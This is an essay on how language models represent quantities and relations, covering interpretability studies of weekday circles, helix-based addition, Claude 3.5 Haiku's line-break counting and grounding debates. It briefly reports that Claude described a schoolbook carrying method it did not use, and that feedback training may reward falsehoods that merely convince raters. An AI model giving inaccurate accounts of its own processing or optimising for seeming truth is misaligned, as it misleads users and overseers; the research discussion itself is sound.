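They then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Of the 49 weekday problems, Mistral 7B solved 31 and Llama 3 8B solved 29. Of the 144 month problems, Mistral solved 125 and Llama solved 143. To test whether the models used the circle, the researchers fitted a probe that mapped the activation at the day's name to a point on a circle. They moved this point to another day's position and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer nearly as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. When they tried points at many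 angles and distances from the centre, Mistral's answer depended on the angle.

GPT-2 also has the circles, but it solved only 8 of the weekday problems and 10 of the month problems. So a model can have a circle in its activations for a concept without being able to calculate with that concept.

Engels and colleagues found no activations between neighbouring days on the circle in ordinary text, but "very early on Monday" shifted Mistral's activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday. This suggested that the circle might represent continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but interpreted them differently. Clock times moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of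 similar size.

They also used prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the weekday circle changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. They then used early and late times to derive a direction outside the circle's plane. A push of the same size in that direction moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Llama therefore seems to represent the time of day, but not on the weekday circle.

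Gupta and colleagues then moved an activation steadily around the circle at the second layer. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between, so it rose in seven steps. The same movement at layer 28, close to the output, gave a smoother result. Late in a network, changing an activation affects the output probabilities fairly directly, and few layers remain that could treat similar activations alike. Smooth changes from late interventions are therefore poor evidence that a code is continuous.

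The steps resemble Shea's regions, in which later layers respond in nearly the same way to every point. They may arise partly because the model has seven separate words to choose from, but some of the pattern remained when Gupta and colleagues removed those words from the output. Prompts about uncertainty didn't fill the gaps either. For "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved towards the centre of the circle and stayed close to the line for one of the two days. If later layers use distance from the centre, this is a mixed code, nominal for the day and graded for confidence.

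The order of the days around the circle could still matter, since a model might add two days by rotating two-sevenths of a turn. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for this rotation in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the model adds ordinary numbers instead. When asked what month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February.

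Their evidence comes from moving part of an activation between prompts. They took the part that carried the answer at layer 18 of a month question and inserted it into an ordinary addition problem. In over 60 per cent of cases, the model gave the unconverted sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100, and it never gave a month. Questions whose sums were 3 and 15 produced different numbers, even though both answers are March. In the reverse transfer, inserting the result of 6 + 8 into a month question produced "February". The circle for the answer didn't reliably appear at the final position until layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the addition.

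This is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues. Moving the point on the circle changes which day the model treats as the one in the question, but later layers may only convert each day into a number, which requires only a list of seven entries. The order around the circle would go unused, like the loudness of the alarm calls. As Gupta and colleagues note, correlations in the training data can produce circular arrangements even if the model doesn't use the order. The two groups studied different models, so Mistral might still compute by rotating around the circle, but the circle is much weaker evidence of an analogue code than it first seemed.

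### Adding by rotation

Numbers provide a better case. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation for a number a as a matrix multiplied by a list of nine values: a itself, and the pair

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each pair is a position on a circle, and one trip around the circle takes T steps. A circle combined with a steady movement along a line makes a helix, like a spring. Here four circles share one line, so they call the shape a "generalized helix".

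To add two numbers, the model can add their angles on each circle. For 36 + 59, the angles are as follows, with full turns removed:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum of the angles | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | 180° |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | 0° |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | 180° |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 342° |

The circle with period 2 encodes whether the answer is odd, the circle with period 10 encodes its last digit, and the circle with period 100 encodes its rough size.

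Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use this structure by taking a prompt with the wrong first number and replacing the activation at that number with their helix for the right one. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. The circles without the line raised it by 6.83, but a polynomial curve with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no real effect. Numbers left out of the fit also fell where the rule predicted.

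In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the final token position. Feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into the answer. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that adds the angles. They suspect the model uses identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which require multiplying a function of one number by a function of the other.

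Feucht and colleagues supply part of this missing step for Llama-3.1-8B. Each neuron in the model's feed-forward networks multiplies two quantities that it computes from the activation. In layer 18, they found 28 neurons that matter for addition and for questions about days, months and hours. For the calendar and clock questions, about 17 of these neurons compute one quantity mainly from the first number and the other mainly from the second. Disabling all 28 reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, whereas disabling all the other neurons in the layer's feed-forward network reduced it only to 86 per cent.

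Using several circles also helps the model tell nearby numbers apart despite noise. The numbers 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with period 100, but they are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10 and on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. When Feucht and colleagues disabled only the two neurons that signal odd and even sums, the model gave more probability to the numbers on either side of the right answer. The rest of the code still indicates roughly the right number, as we'd expect from an analogue code with limited resolution.

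This is the strongest case so far for an analogue code inside language models. One rule covers all the numbers, and on each circle similar vehicles carry similar contents. The models also use the code to get sums right. But the code doesn't capture everything about how they represent numbers. For integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions. Other models may need a different method. Gemma-2-9B, for example, receives each digit as a separate token and has to combine the digits somehow.

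### What the tools assume

The tools researchers use to read activations can affect which format they find. A linear probe fits a single direction. If a model represents the days of the week as seven points around a circle, a straight line can easily separate each point from the others, so researchers who trained one probe for each day would get seven successful probes and could conclude that the model has seven unrelated features. They would find the circle only if they looked for two coordinates at once.

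Sparse autoencoders, which Engels and colleagues used to find the weekday circles, build in more assumptions. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to reconstruct a model's activations from a small number of features. It approximates an activation x as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where each d is a fixed direction and each z is a strength that can't be negative. Training keeps the reconstruction close to x and keeps most of the z's at zero. So the method assumes that activations are sums of a few directions, each present to some degree, which is the linear representation hypothesis again.

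Sparse autoencoders often find features that people can interpret. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When Anthropic amplified it, the model named the bridge when asked about the most calorific food at McDonald's. But they note that researchers still dispute whether these features are the model's own, since some don't generalise to new data and some reflect statistical quirks.

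An autoencoder can split a curve into many separate features, as a circle of radius 1 illustrates. Three directions, 120 degrees apart, can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly, with at most two active at a time. If the autoencoder may use only one feature at a time, it needs many more directions for a good reconstruction. With n evenly spaced directions, the worst error is sin(180°/n), which is 0.43 for seven directions and 0.09 for 36. But with 36, each feature responds only to a ten-degree slice, and the list of features doesn't show that the slices form a circle.

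Bhalla and colleagues call this second solution "tiling". In artificial data built from known curves, they found that the outcome depended on how many features could be active at once. When about four could be active, a small group of features captured each whole curve. With fewer, the autoencoder broke the curves into pieces, and with more, many redundant features responded to the same point. In a real language model, they found a mixture of whole-curve and piecemeal solutions.

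They think this explains some familiar problems with sparse autoencoders. Two training runs can divide the same curve in different places and produce different features. Amplifying one feature can push an activation off the curve instead of along it. To recover the curves, they look for groups of features that tend to occur together or exclude one another. Engels and colleagues had grouped features with similar directions, but Bhalla and colleagues argue that this isn't always enough. A study of how a model tracks the length of a line of text, described in the next section, also found features that divide up a curve.

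Autoencoders can make a continuous code look like a set of labels, and fitting a smooth curve can lead to the opposite mistake. The curve that Gupta and colleagues tested passes through the average activations for each of seven days, and the fitting procedure fills in all the points between them. With either method, we need to know how later layers respond to the differences it has removed or added.

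### How a model adds 36 and 59

This problem affects the best-known example of arithmetic in a language model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, March 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 without writing out any steps. It approximated the model's feed-forward networks with sparse features, much like those of a sparse autoencoder, and then mapped which features influenced which others.

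They found two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer from the approximate sizes of the two numbers. The other responds to the numbers' last digits, 6 and 9, and favours answers that end in 5. Neither path could find the answer alone, but if the first narrows it to somewhere from 88 to 97, the second leaves only 95, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5.

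The estimate of size looks analogue, since nearby numbers lead to nearby estimates. The path for the last digit looks more like a nominal code. Anthropic describes features such as the one for 6 and 9 as entries in a "lookup table", like the addition facts that children memorise. In a table, the entry for 6 and 9 need not be related to the entry for 6 and 8, and we could relabel the digits as freely as token numbers. On this reading, the model uses an analogue code and a nominal code together in one sum, which would be a good example for Mallory.

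The helix suggests another reading, in which both paths use graded codes. The last digit is a position on the circle with period 10, so a single rule, adding the angles, gives the right last digit for all 100 pairs of digits. Sparse features could split this rotation into pieces that look like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. The circle with period 100 could supply the estimate of size. The two paths would then use the same kind of code at different resolutions.

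For GPT-J and Llama-3.1-8B, the second reading is more plausible because the evidence for circles includes interventions. When Feucht and colleagues set the angles in Llama to match a chosen sum, the model's answer tended to follow, though they had to exaggerate the signal tenfold. We can't assume that Claude 3.5 Haiku works the same way. The neurons in Llama also make the distinction between a table and a rotation less sharp. Each neuron responds to particular combinations of inputs, rather like an entry in a table, but the neurons' outputs add up to a vector that points to the right place on a circle, so a table with entries ordered in this way can implement a rotation.

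Shea's test could help show whether Haiku's path for the last digit uses a graded or a nominal code. Researchers could move the activation that carries "ends in 6" a little towards "ends in 7" and see how the answer changes. They could also weaken the path and see which mistakes the model makes. A graded code should make 94 and 96 more common mistakes than 92 or 97, while a nominal code should give 94 and 96 no advantage beyond any that comes from the model's estimate of size.

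Claude's explanation of how it adds is evidence about how people describe addition, but only weak evidence about which codes it used. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's blog post about the research, reports that when Claude was asked how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. This is partly right, since one path does depend on the 6 and the 9. But the researchers found no carrying of the 1, and the explanation leaves out the estimate of size. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

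## Evidence that models compute with relations between activations

The rotation code for addition is analogue, but it doesn't settle the dispute between Mallory and Maley over whether structural representation is a separate format. To settle it, we need a case in which a trained model computes with a relation between two activations. The most detailed candidate comes from the task of deciding when to start a new line.

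### Counting characters

Emails, source code and scanned articles often have lines of limited width, so a model trained on them has to learn to predict line breaks. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example, the lines hold about 50 characters and the text stops after "also called", 42 characters into a line. If the next word is "tin", it fits, but "aluminum" needs ten characters, counting its space and full stop, so the model should break the line before it.

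A person can see how much room is left on a line, but Haiku receives only token numbers, which don't include the tokens' lengths, and has to infer the maximum line width from earlier lines. Still, when the researchers rewrapped ordinary prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku predicted the line breaks well by the third line.

The model keeps a running count of the characters since the last line break. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay on a curve that twists through about six dimensions rather than along a single direction, even though a linear probe predicts the count almost perfectly. Sparse features divide this curve into ten overlapping stretches, such as one for roughly 35 to 55 characters and another for 45 to 65. The stretches get wider as the count rises, much as animals' sense of number gets coarser for larger numbers.

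To keep 150 counts far enough apart on a straight line, the model would need very large values for the high counts. On a curve, all the activations can have similar lengths while neighbouring counts remain distinguishable. But the similarity between activations on the curve doesn't fall steadily as the counts get farther apart. It drops, becomes negative, and then rises again a little.

Attention heads in the first two layers build the count. One head attends to the last line break for about the first four tokens of a line, and during those tokens it adds a vector for a count between 5 and 20. After that, it adds a vector for a count of about 40, adjusted up if recent tokens are long and down if they are short. Other heads cover other ranges, and the outputs of all these heads add up to an approximate count. Probes for the exact count after these layers are typically off by about five characters.

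### Comparing two lengths

A count of 42 nearly fills a line of 50 characters but not a line of 100, so the model has to compare the count with the width of the earlier lines. It stores that width at the line-break token, on a second curve. The two curves are initially only weakly aligned. Even the best-matching pairs of count and width have a cosine similarity of about 0.25, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way.

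Some attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compute a query from the count and a key from the width. After the query and key matrices have acted, the best-matching pairs of counts and widths have a similarity of almost 1, and each count best matches a width slightly larger than itself. A boundary head therefore attends to the line break when the line is nearly full, whatever the limit is. In a randomly chosen head from the same layer, the counts and widths show almost no pattern.

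A circle is enough to show how this works. Suppose the model places a count i and a width k on a circle of radius 1, with 2 degrees for each character, and W_Q turns the count forward by 10 degrees, or five characters. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so the score is

cos(2° × (k − i − 5))

which depends only on the difference between k and i. The score is 1 for a line with 45 of its 50 characters filled and also for one with 75 of 80, but 0.87 for one with 30 of 50. If the model stored each length as a single number, a head could only multiply the two numbers and rescale the result. A half-empty line with 40 of 80 characters would then score 3,200, and a nearly full one with 45 of 50 only 2,250.

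In the toy head that computed differences of temperature, softmax removed the comparison because the query's temperature shifted every score by the same amount. Here the comparison still affects attention after softmax. If we multiply the cosines by 5 and give another token a fixed score of 4, the line break gets 73 per cent of the attention when the line has 45 of 50 characters, 58 per cent at 30 characters and 4 per cent at 5 characters.

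A single boundary head can't determine how many characters are left in the line, because its response rises and then falls as that number changes. Gurnee and colleagues found one that gives similar outputs with 5 characters left and with 17. The model combines about three of these heads, each with a different offset, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the values that matter.

The model still has to work out whether the next word fits. Late in the network, a single activation represents both the number of characters remaining and the length of the word the model expects, in nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Haiku therefore compares lengths twice, first with a boundary head that compares activations at two positions, and then by using two quantities represented in one activation.

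### What the interventions changed

When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the part of an early activation that carries the count, the model got much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly worse at predicting anything else. In the "aluminum" text, they also replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Similar interventions on the number of characters remaining also worked.

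They also found what they call a "visual illusion". Some of the heads that measure line length normally attend from one line break to the previous one. In listings of code changes, they attend instead to the string "@@", after which a new count may begin. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" text drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of the next one, even though the insertion did not make the line longer. The researchers tried 180 two-character strings. Most had only a moderate effect, and those that disrupted the prediction most also tended to draw the heads' attention away.

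These results are good evidence that the model uses the count, but they don't isolate the comparison, since changing the count changes both an activation and its relation to the width. The evidence for the comparison comes from the boundary heads' weights and from their attention on real text, which peaks at different distances from the end of the line, as expected from the weights. Overwriting the attention score would be a more direct test. Researchers could also raise both the count and the width by ten characters, which should leave the model's prediction unchanged if it relies on the difference.

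### Whether the comparison is structural

In Shea's terms, the activations for the count and the width are the vehicles. The relation between them is how well they match in the boundary head, and this match represents how close the current line is to the earlier line's length.

Shea describes a circuit that adds two firing rates, and he doesn't count the relation between those rates as a representation. This raises a difficulty, because we could likewise describe a boundary head as taking a count and a width and giving their difference. The line-breaking mechanism would then be an example of the main subject of Shea's paper, organised codes that make a computation easy without any relation carrying content.

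In the adding circuit, however, each neuron contributes the same amount whatever the other one does, while in a boundary head the effect of a count depends on the width. This difference alone can't be enough to meet Shea's definition, because a neuron that multiplied two rates would then meet it too. More importantly, an attention score sets how much information passes from one position to another, much as one place cell's activation of the next links two places, rather than being one more activation alongside the other two. The boundary head's comparison therefore seems to meet the definition, though less clearly than place cells do.

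An example in Artiga's *Understanding Structural Representations* supports this reading. Some insects store a snapshot of the view from a place where they found food. They later compare it with their current view and move to reduce the difference, which represents their distance from the food. Artiga counts this as structural representation even on a fairly demanding definition. In Haiku, the stored width corresponds to the snapshot and the running count to the current view.

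Artiga also discusses a test for whether a system uses a relation. We weaken the correspondence between the relations, keep each vehicle matched to its own content, and see whether the system does worse. A cell that responds to light fails this test, because we could reassign its firing rates in any order and the animal would do equally well, as long as each rate still corresponded to one intensity and had the right effect downstream. A boundary head passes, because if we shuffled the counts along their curve, each activation would still identify one count, but in general no choice of W_Q could line the shuffled counts up with the widths.

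A boundary head is close to an ideal example of what Mallory expects attention heads to do. But the relation it uses is not distance between the activations themselves, which are poorly aligned until the head's matrices act on them. The relation is also asymmetric, since the head matches the count to a slightly larger width. Both points give Mallory further reason to drop the word "distance" and speak of whatever relation the head computes.

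Maley can accept all of this evidence. Line lengths and the number of characters remaining are both magnitudes. Since he separates representations from the computations on them, he can say that Haiku has two analogue representations and a head that compares them. He would have to find the ordering in the position along each curve, because a single head's attention rises and then falls as the line fills up.

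Maley's terms don't capture the difference between Haiku's two comparisons. Blocking attention to the line break should interfere with the first comparison, while the second needs only the activation at the current position. Mallory's distinction is worth keeping because we can use it to decide where to intervene, even if Maley prefers to call it a distinction between computations. However, the line-breaking study can't test Maley's restriction to magnitudes, because every quantity in the study can be larger or smaller.

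### Maps learned from a prompt

Two nodes in a graph either are neighbours or aren't, so a model that used this relation would be a harder case for Maley. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They took a random walk on the grid, moving from each word to one of its neighbours, and gave Llama-3.1-8B the resulting list. To continue the list correctly, the model had to name a neighbour of the last word.

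As the list got longer, the average activations for the words shifted until a two-dimensional plot of them looked like the grid. The same happened with a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as expected from their ordinary meanings, but on opposite sides of the ring in a later one. When the words were days of the week in a scrambled order, the usual weekday circle stayed in the two most prominent dimensions and the new ring appeared in the next two.

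Park and colleagues measured the effect with Dirichlet energy, the sum of |h_i − h_j|² over all pairs of neighbouring words, where h_i is the average activation for word i. The energy fell as the list grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. They took this to mean that the model infers the structure of the graph and then uses it.

But a map-like arrangement can also be a by-product of copying. Take four words in a row, A, B, C and D, with one-hot vectors, so that every pair is 1.41 apart. Now add to each word's vector the average of its neighbours' vectors:

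| Word | New vector | Distance from A |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B | (½, 1, ½, 0) | 0.71 |
| C | (0, ½, 1, ½) | 1.58 |
| D | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 |

The distances now follow the order of the row, although each word received information only about the words next to it. A model might produce this arrangement without using the distances, by recording which words have appeared together so that it can copy them later.

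A 2026 blog post by Arditi argued that copying by induction heads fully explains the results. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (*Belief or Circuitry?*, 2026) think that copying and inference about the graph work together. They mixed stretches of walks on a grid and on a ring that shared the same words, and found both graphs in the activations at once, in separate dimensions.

They then took a prompt based on the ring and replaced its final activation with one from a grid prompt that ended in the same word. In late layers, this shifted the model's preference almost completely from ring neighbours to grid neighbours. The model also favoured grid neighbours that had never been adjacent in the ring prompt, which they took as evidence against simple copying. Adding only the average difference between grid and ring activations, a weaker intervention, produced about 45 per cent of the full change,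 while random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect.

These interventions show that the final activation carries information about which graph the model is following, but not that the model uses distances between words. The inserted activation came from a grid prompt, and a 1,400-word walk on such a small grid would almost certainly have crossed every link. Even if the grid neighbours were new to the ring prompt, the activation could simply carry a list of next words copied from the grid prompt. The geometry also fits the argument imperfectly. On Kowalyshyn and colleagues' normalised energy measure, a lower value means that neighbours are closer together, but the value for the ring rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the prompt got longer.

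A model with a usable map of the graph should be able to use it for more than continuing the walk. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The models could usually continue a walk that was already part of their own reply. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to start a reply before giving the next word, even though their activations matched the graph equally well or slightly better.

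In a harder task, the models saw a walk followed by examples of a rule, such as matching each word with the word two steps below it on the grid. They then had to apply the rule to a new word. The highest accuracy was about 40 per cent, on the smaller grid. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75 per cent, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle. The arrangement of the words in the models' activations also became less grid-like during the examples, when a grid would have been useful. Lepori and colleagues conclude that representations learned from a prompt are "largely inert", meaning that a probe can find them but the model can't use them for a new task.

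GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning, did better when the words were in a row, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may have no trouble with grids. But a model that solved a grid by writing it out and reading the answer from the text would be relying on the text rather than on distances between its activations.

The prompt studies therefore show a relation between activations but don't provide good evidence that the model uses it. A better test would move one word's activation to another word's position on the plotted grid and ask the model for the word two steps below. If the model uses the relation, its answer should change to match the new position, including for pairs of words that never appeared side by side.

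### Trees between words

Researchers looked for structure in distances between activations long before these experiments. In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning published *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, which asked whether those distances match distances in a grammatical tree. They trained a matrix B so that, for any two words i and j in a sentence,

|B(h_i − h_j)|² ≈ the number of links between i and j in the tree

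In "the keys to the cabinet are", for example, "cabinet" is right next to "are" but three links away from it in the syntax tree, through "to" and "keys". The probe recovered much of the tree for new sentences from the activations of two early models, ELMo and BERT. However, the probe computes these distances, and Hewitt and Manning didn't test whether the models use them.

*What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) later intervened on activations so that a probe would read a different tree from the same ambiguous sentence. Some BERT-based models changed their predictions accordingly, which suggests that they use something like tree distance. But this evidence has the same gap as the evidence from interventions on line length.

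Klein's argument relies on the mask that hides later words, and BERT has no such mask, so these results count only weakly against it. *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape and colleagues, 2022) is more relevant because it concerns models that have the mask. The researchers trained probes to recover the partial tree that a parser would have built up to each word, and used them to change how the models continued ambiguous sentences.

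This weakens Klein's claim that there is no obvious way for later positions to carry a tree. If the models rely on these partial trees when they continue a sentence, they have a derived tree-like format in Klein's sense.

### When a mapping fits anything

Every study in this section relies on a mapping from activations to lengths, places or trees. If researchers can choose the mapping freely, finding a match means little. Artiga gives the example of a cell in a cricket's ear that is either on or off, depending on whether a bat is calling. If we map the relation "fires 50 times faster than" to the relation "has 20,000 times the frequency of", the cell mirrors a structure in the world, even though the cricket only needs to know whether there is a bat.

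Interventions don't automatically solve this problem. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm, map its variables to parts of a network's activations, and check that changing an activation has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping is unrestricted, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable.

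A mapping can itself perform the computation we attribute to the network. As a rough illustration, suppose that no two texts produce exactly the same activation. The activation then determines the text, so a powerful enough mapping could recover the text, count the characters and report how many remain. To change the number remaining, the mapping could find a text with the desired number and insert its activation. Every test might succeed even though only the mapping calculated the number.

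Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear mappings, but Sutter and colleagues point out that causal abstraction doesn't require mappings to be linear. Without the restriction, we have no principled way to weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity, but imposing it means assuming something about how networks encode information. That assumption has some basis, since attention heads and feed-forward networks both begin by multiplying activations by matrices. But feed-forward networks then apply a non-linear function, so they could use a code that no linear mapping would reveal.

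Testing a mapping on new cases, as Hewitt and Manning did with new sentences, rules out mappings that merely list the right answers. But the mapping that counts characters would also work on new texts, because it contains a general method. Researchers can guard against this by applying the same procedure to an untrained network. If the procedure succeeds there too, its success comes from the mapping rather than anything the network learned.

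Mallory's and Shea's requirement that the network use the relation provides a stricter check, as long as we don't establish use through the same flexible mapping. The line-breaking study does well on this check. Gurnee and colleagues fitted linear probes to find the directions for each count and width, but the transformation that aligns those directions comes from the boundary head's own query and key matrices, which the model applies every time it processes a line. For the graphs learned from prompts, nobody has yet identified a comparable operation that uses the distance between two words' places on the map.

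## Whether the contents concern words or the world

When Claude 3.5 Haiku computes where to break a line, the lengths it compares are properties of the text it is processing. Other contents are harder to classify. Activations that vary with a city's longitude might represent where the city is or something about how people write about it, and we can't tell which just from knowing that the code is analogue.

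How much we have to learn to interpret a code depends on its format. In a nominal code, we have to work out the content of each signal separately. Someone who knows which vervet call warns of eagles still has to learn which one warns of snakes. In an analogue code, one rule gives the content of every signal, but more than one rule may fit. If longer flights also take more energy, a bee's dance could represent either distance or energy, and we can't tell which from the order of the dances.

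A structural code leaves even more open, because one pattern of relations can fit several domains. Suppose four dots on a line are 1, 2 and 1 centimetres apart. They could represent four towns with gaps of 10, 20 and 10 kilometres, or four bus departures with gaps of 10, 20 and 10 minutes. They also fit the same towns in reverse order. For a language model, the obvious candidates are the world and the texts that describe it, since cities close together also tend to appear in the same texts.

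### An octopus on the telegraph line

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment about systems that learn only from text. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns the statistical patterns in which signals follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in place of B. Its replies resemble B's, but A uses "coconut" to refer to coconuts, and the octopus has no way to connect the signal with the fruit. Bender and Koller think text-only language models are in the same position.

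They also expected the octopus to fail eventually, for example if A asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. In their version of the story, A may never notice the change, yet the octopus's messages still seem to mean nothing beyond what A reads into them. Better chatbots therefore don't refute the argument, because it doesn't depend on models failing.

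Bender and Koller's argument was about understanding language, but Williams applies it to internal representations. He notes that it is strongest if a state can be about something only through causal contact with it or information about it. Structural correspondence seems to offer another way for a state to be about something. Eichholtz (2023) reports in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* that Anders Søgaard proposed matching a language model's vectors for words with a vision model's vectors for objects, because experiments suggest that the two spaces can have the same geometry. If the octopus had worked out how words relate to one another, it might similarly match this pattern to the relations among things.

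### Matching places or matching texts

Williams thinks correspondences are too easy to find for one alone to determine what an internal relation is about. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain used the distances between its activity patterns, the asteroids wouldn't help explain how the frog catches flies. He therefore divides exploitation into two requirements. Later processing must respond to the internal relation, and the system's success must depend on how well that relation matches the external one. Overwriting an attention score tests the first requirement, but only the second connects the relation to a particular subject.

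A match with the world may also be a by-product. People use colour words in ways that reflect how similar the colours are, so a model that captured only the use of "turquoise" and "navy" would also have activations that mirror this similarity. Similarly, someone who traces a map to practise drawing produces something that matches the city, although the quality of the tracing doesn't depend on the city.

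Williams illustrates the first requirement with an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in which a prompt gave Paris as the capital of France and asked for the capital of Poland. At certain layers, the model added a vector that changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector in other prompts, it could turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. Williams speculates that the model computes the difference between "France" and "Paris" and applies it to "Poland". If so, the model would be using a relation between activations, but the experiment would have had the same result if the model had stored a "capital of" vector and never compared France with Paris.

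The second requirement raises a harder problem, because a text-only model takes in and produces only text, so it doesn't seem to have any tasks that involve cities or coconuts. We could describe its task as naming Poland's capital correctly, or as producing the most probable next token. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it for a while. During that time, a model that answers "Warsaw" fails at the first task but succeeds at the second, because people still write "Warsaw".

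### How training could fix the task

Williams's solution is to look at how the model came to behave as it does. He takes this idea from Shea's 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, which bases a system's tasks on the processes that stabilised its behaviour, such as natural selection or learning from feedback. A frog snaps at small black flying things, but the habit survived because those things were usually nutritious flies. Catching a fly therefore counts as success, unlike catching a black pellet.

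Training a model to predict the next token does not discourage a false sentence when that sentence is the most probable continuation of a text. Many models are then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and may be asked to prefer those that are helpful, honest and harmless. Developers train a second network to predict these preferences and use its ratings to adjust the model further. Williams argues that this stage favours some answers because of what they mean and whether they are true, so producing true answers can become one of the model's tasks.

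The comparison with the frog is imperfect because a fly nourishes a frog whatever anyone thinks of it, while a falsehood that convinces the raters earns the same reward as a truth. This kind of training might therefore only select for answers that seem accurate. Williams could reply that the facts partly explain what seems accurate, because raters know some of them and can look up others. The reply works better for the capital of Poland than for obscure subjects that raters can't check. It works best when the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as when developers reward a model for writing code that passes tests.

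Williams also allows that a model without this later training might represent the world as a step towards predicting text. To continue a story told by someone bad at geography, for example, it might start from the real capitals and then adjust its answer to include a likely mistake. Or it might rely only on which words usually occur together. The model's overall task is the same in both cases, so we have to look at how it performs that task to tell which it is doing.

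### Perth, Sydney and Jakarta

Distances between cities provide a test of whether a model's map reflects the world or the texts it learned from. Perth is closer to Jakarta (about 3,000 kilometres) than to Sydney (about 3,300). English texts presumably mention Perth with Sydney much more often, so a map based on texts should put Perth closer to Sydney. The probes that recovered latitude and longitude from Pythia's activations don't show which map the model uses, since Gurnee and Tegmark fitted them to real coordinates. And because Pythia learned only to predict text, its success on Williams's account would depend on the probability of its answers rather than their truth.

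Williams describes a later experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023) on two other models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They changed the activation for a city so that a probe would place the city closer to, or farther from, its real coordinates. Moving it farther made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while moving it closer helped only slightly. This suggests that the models use something about the geometry. But Williams notes that both models had learned only to predict text, so Chen and colleagues should have measured success by probability. They also varied only how well the activations matched real places, not how well they matched patterns in text.

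Their choice of task causes another problem. Cities in the same country tend to appear in the same texts, so a map of which cities appear together would also be good for naming a city's country. Asking whether Perth is closer to Sydney or Jakarta would better distinguish that map from a geographical one, as long as the training text didn't often state the answer.

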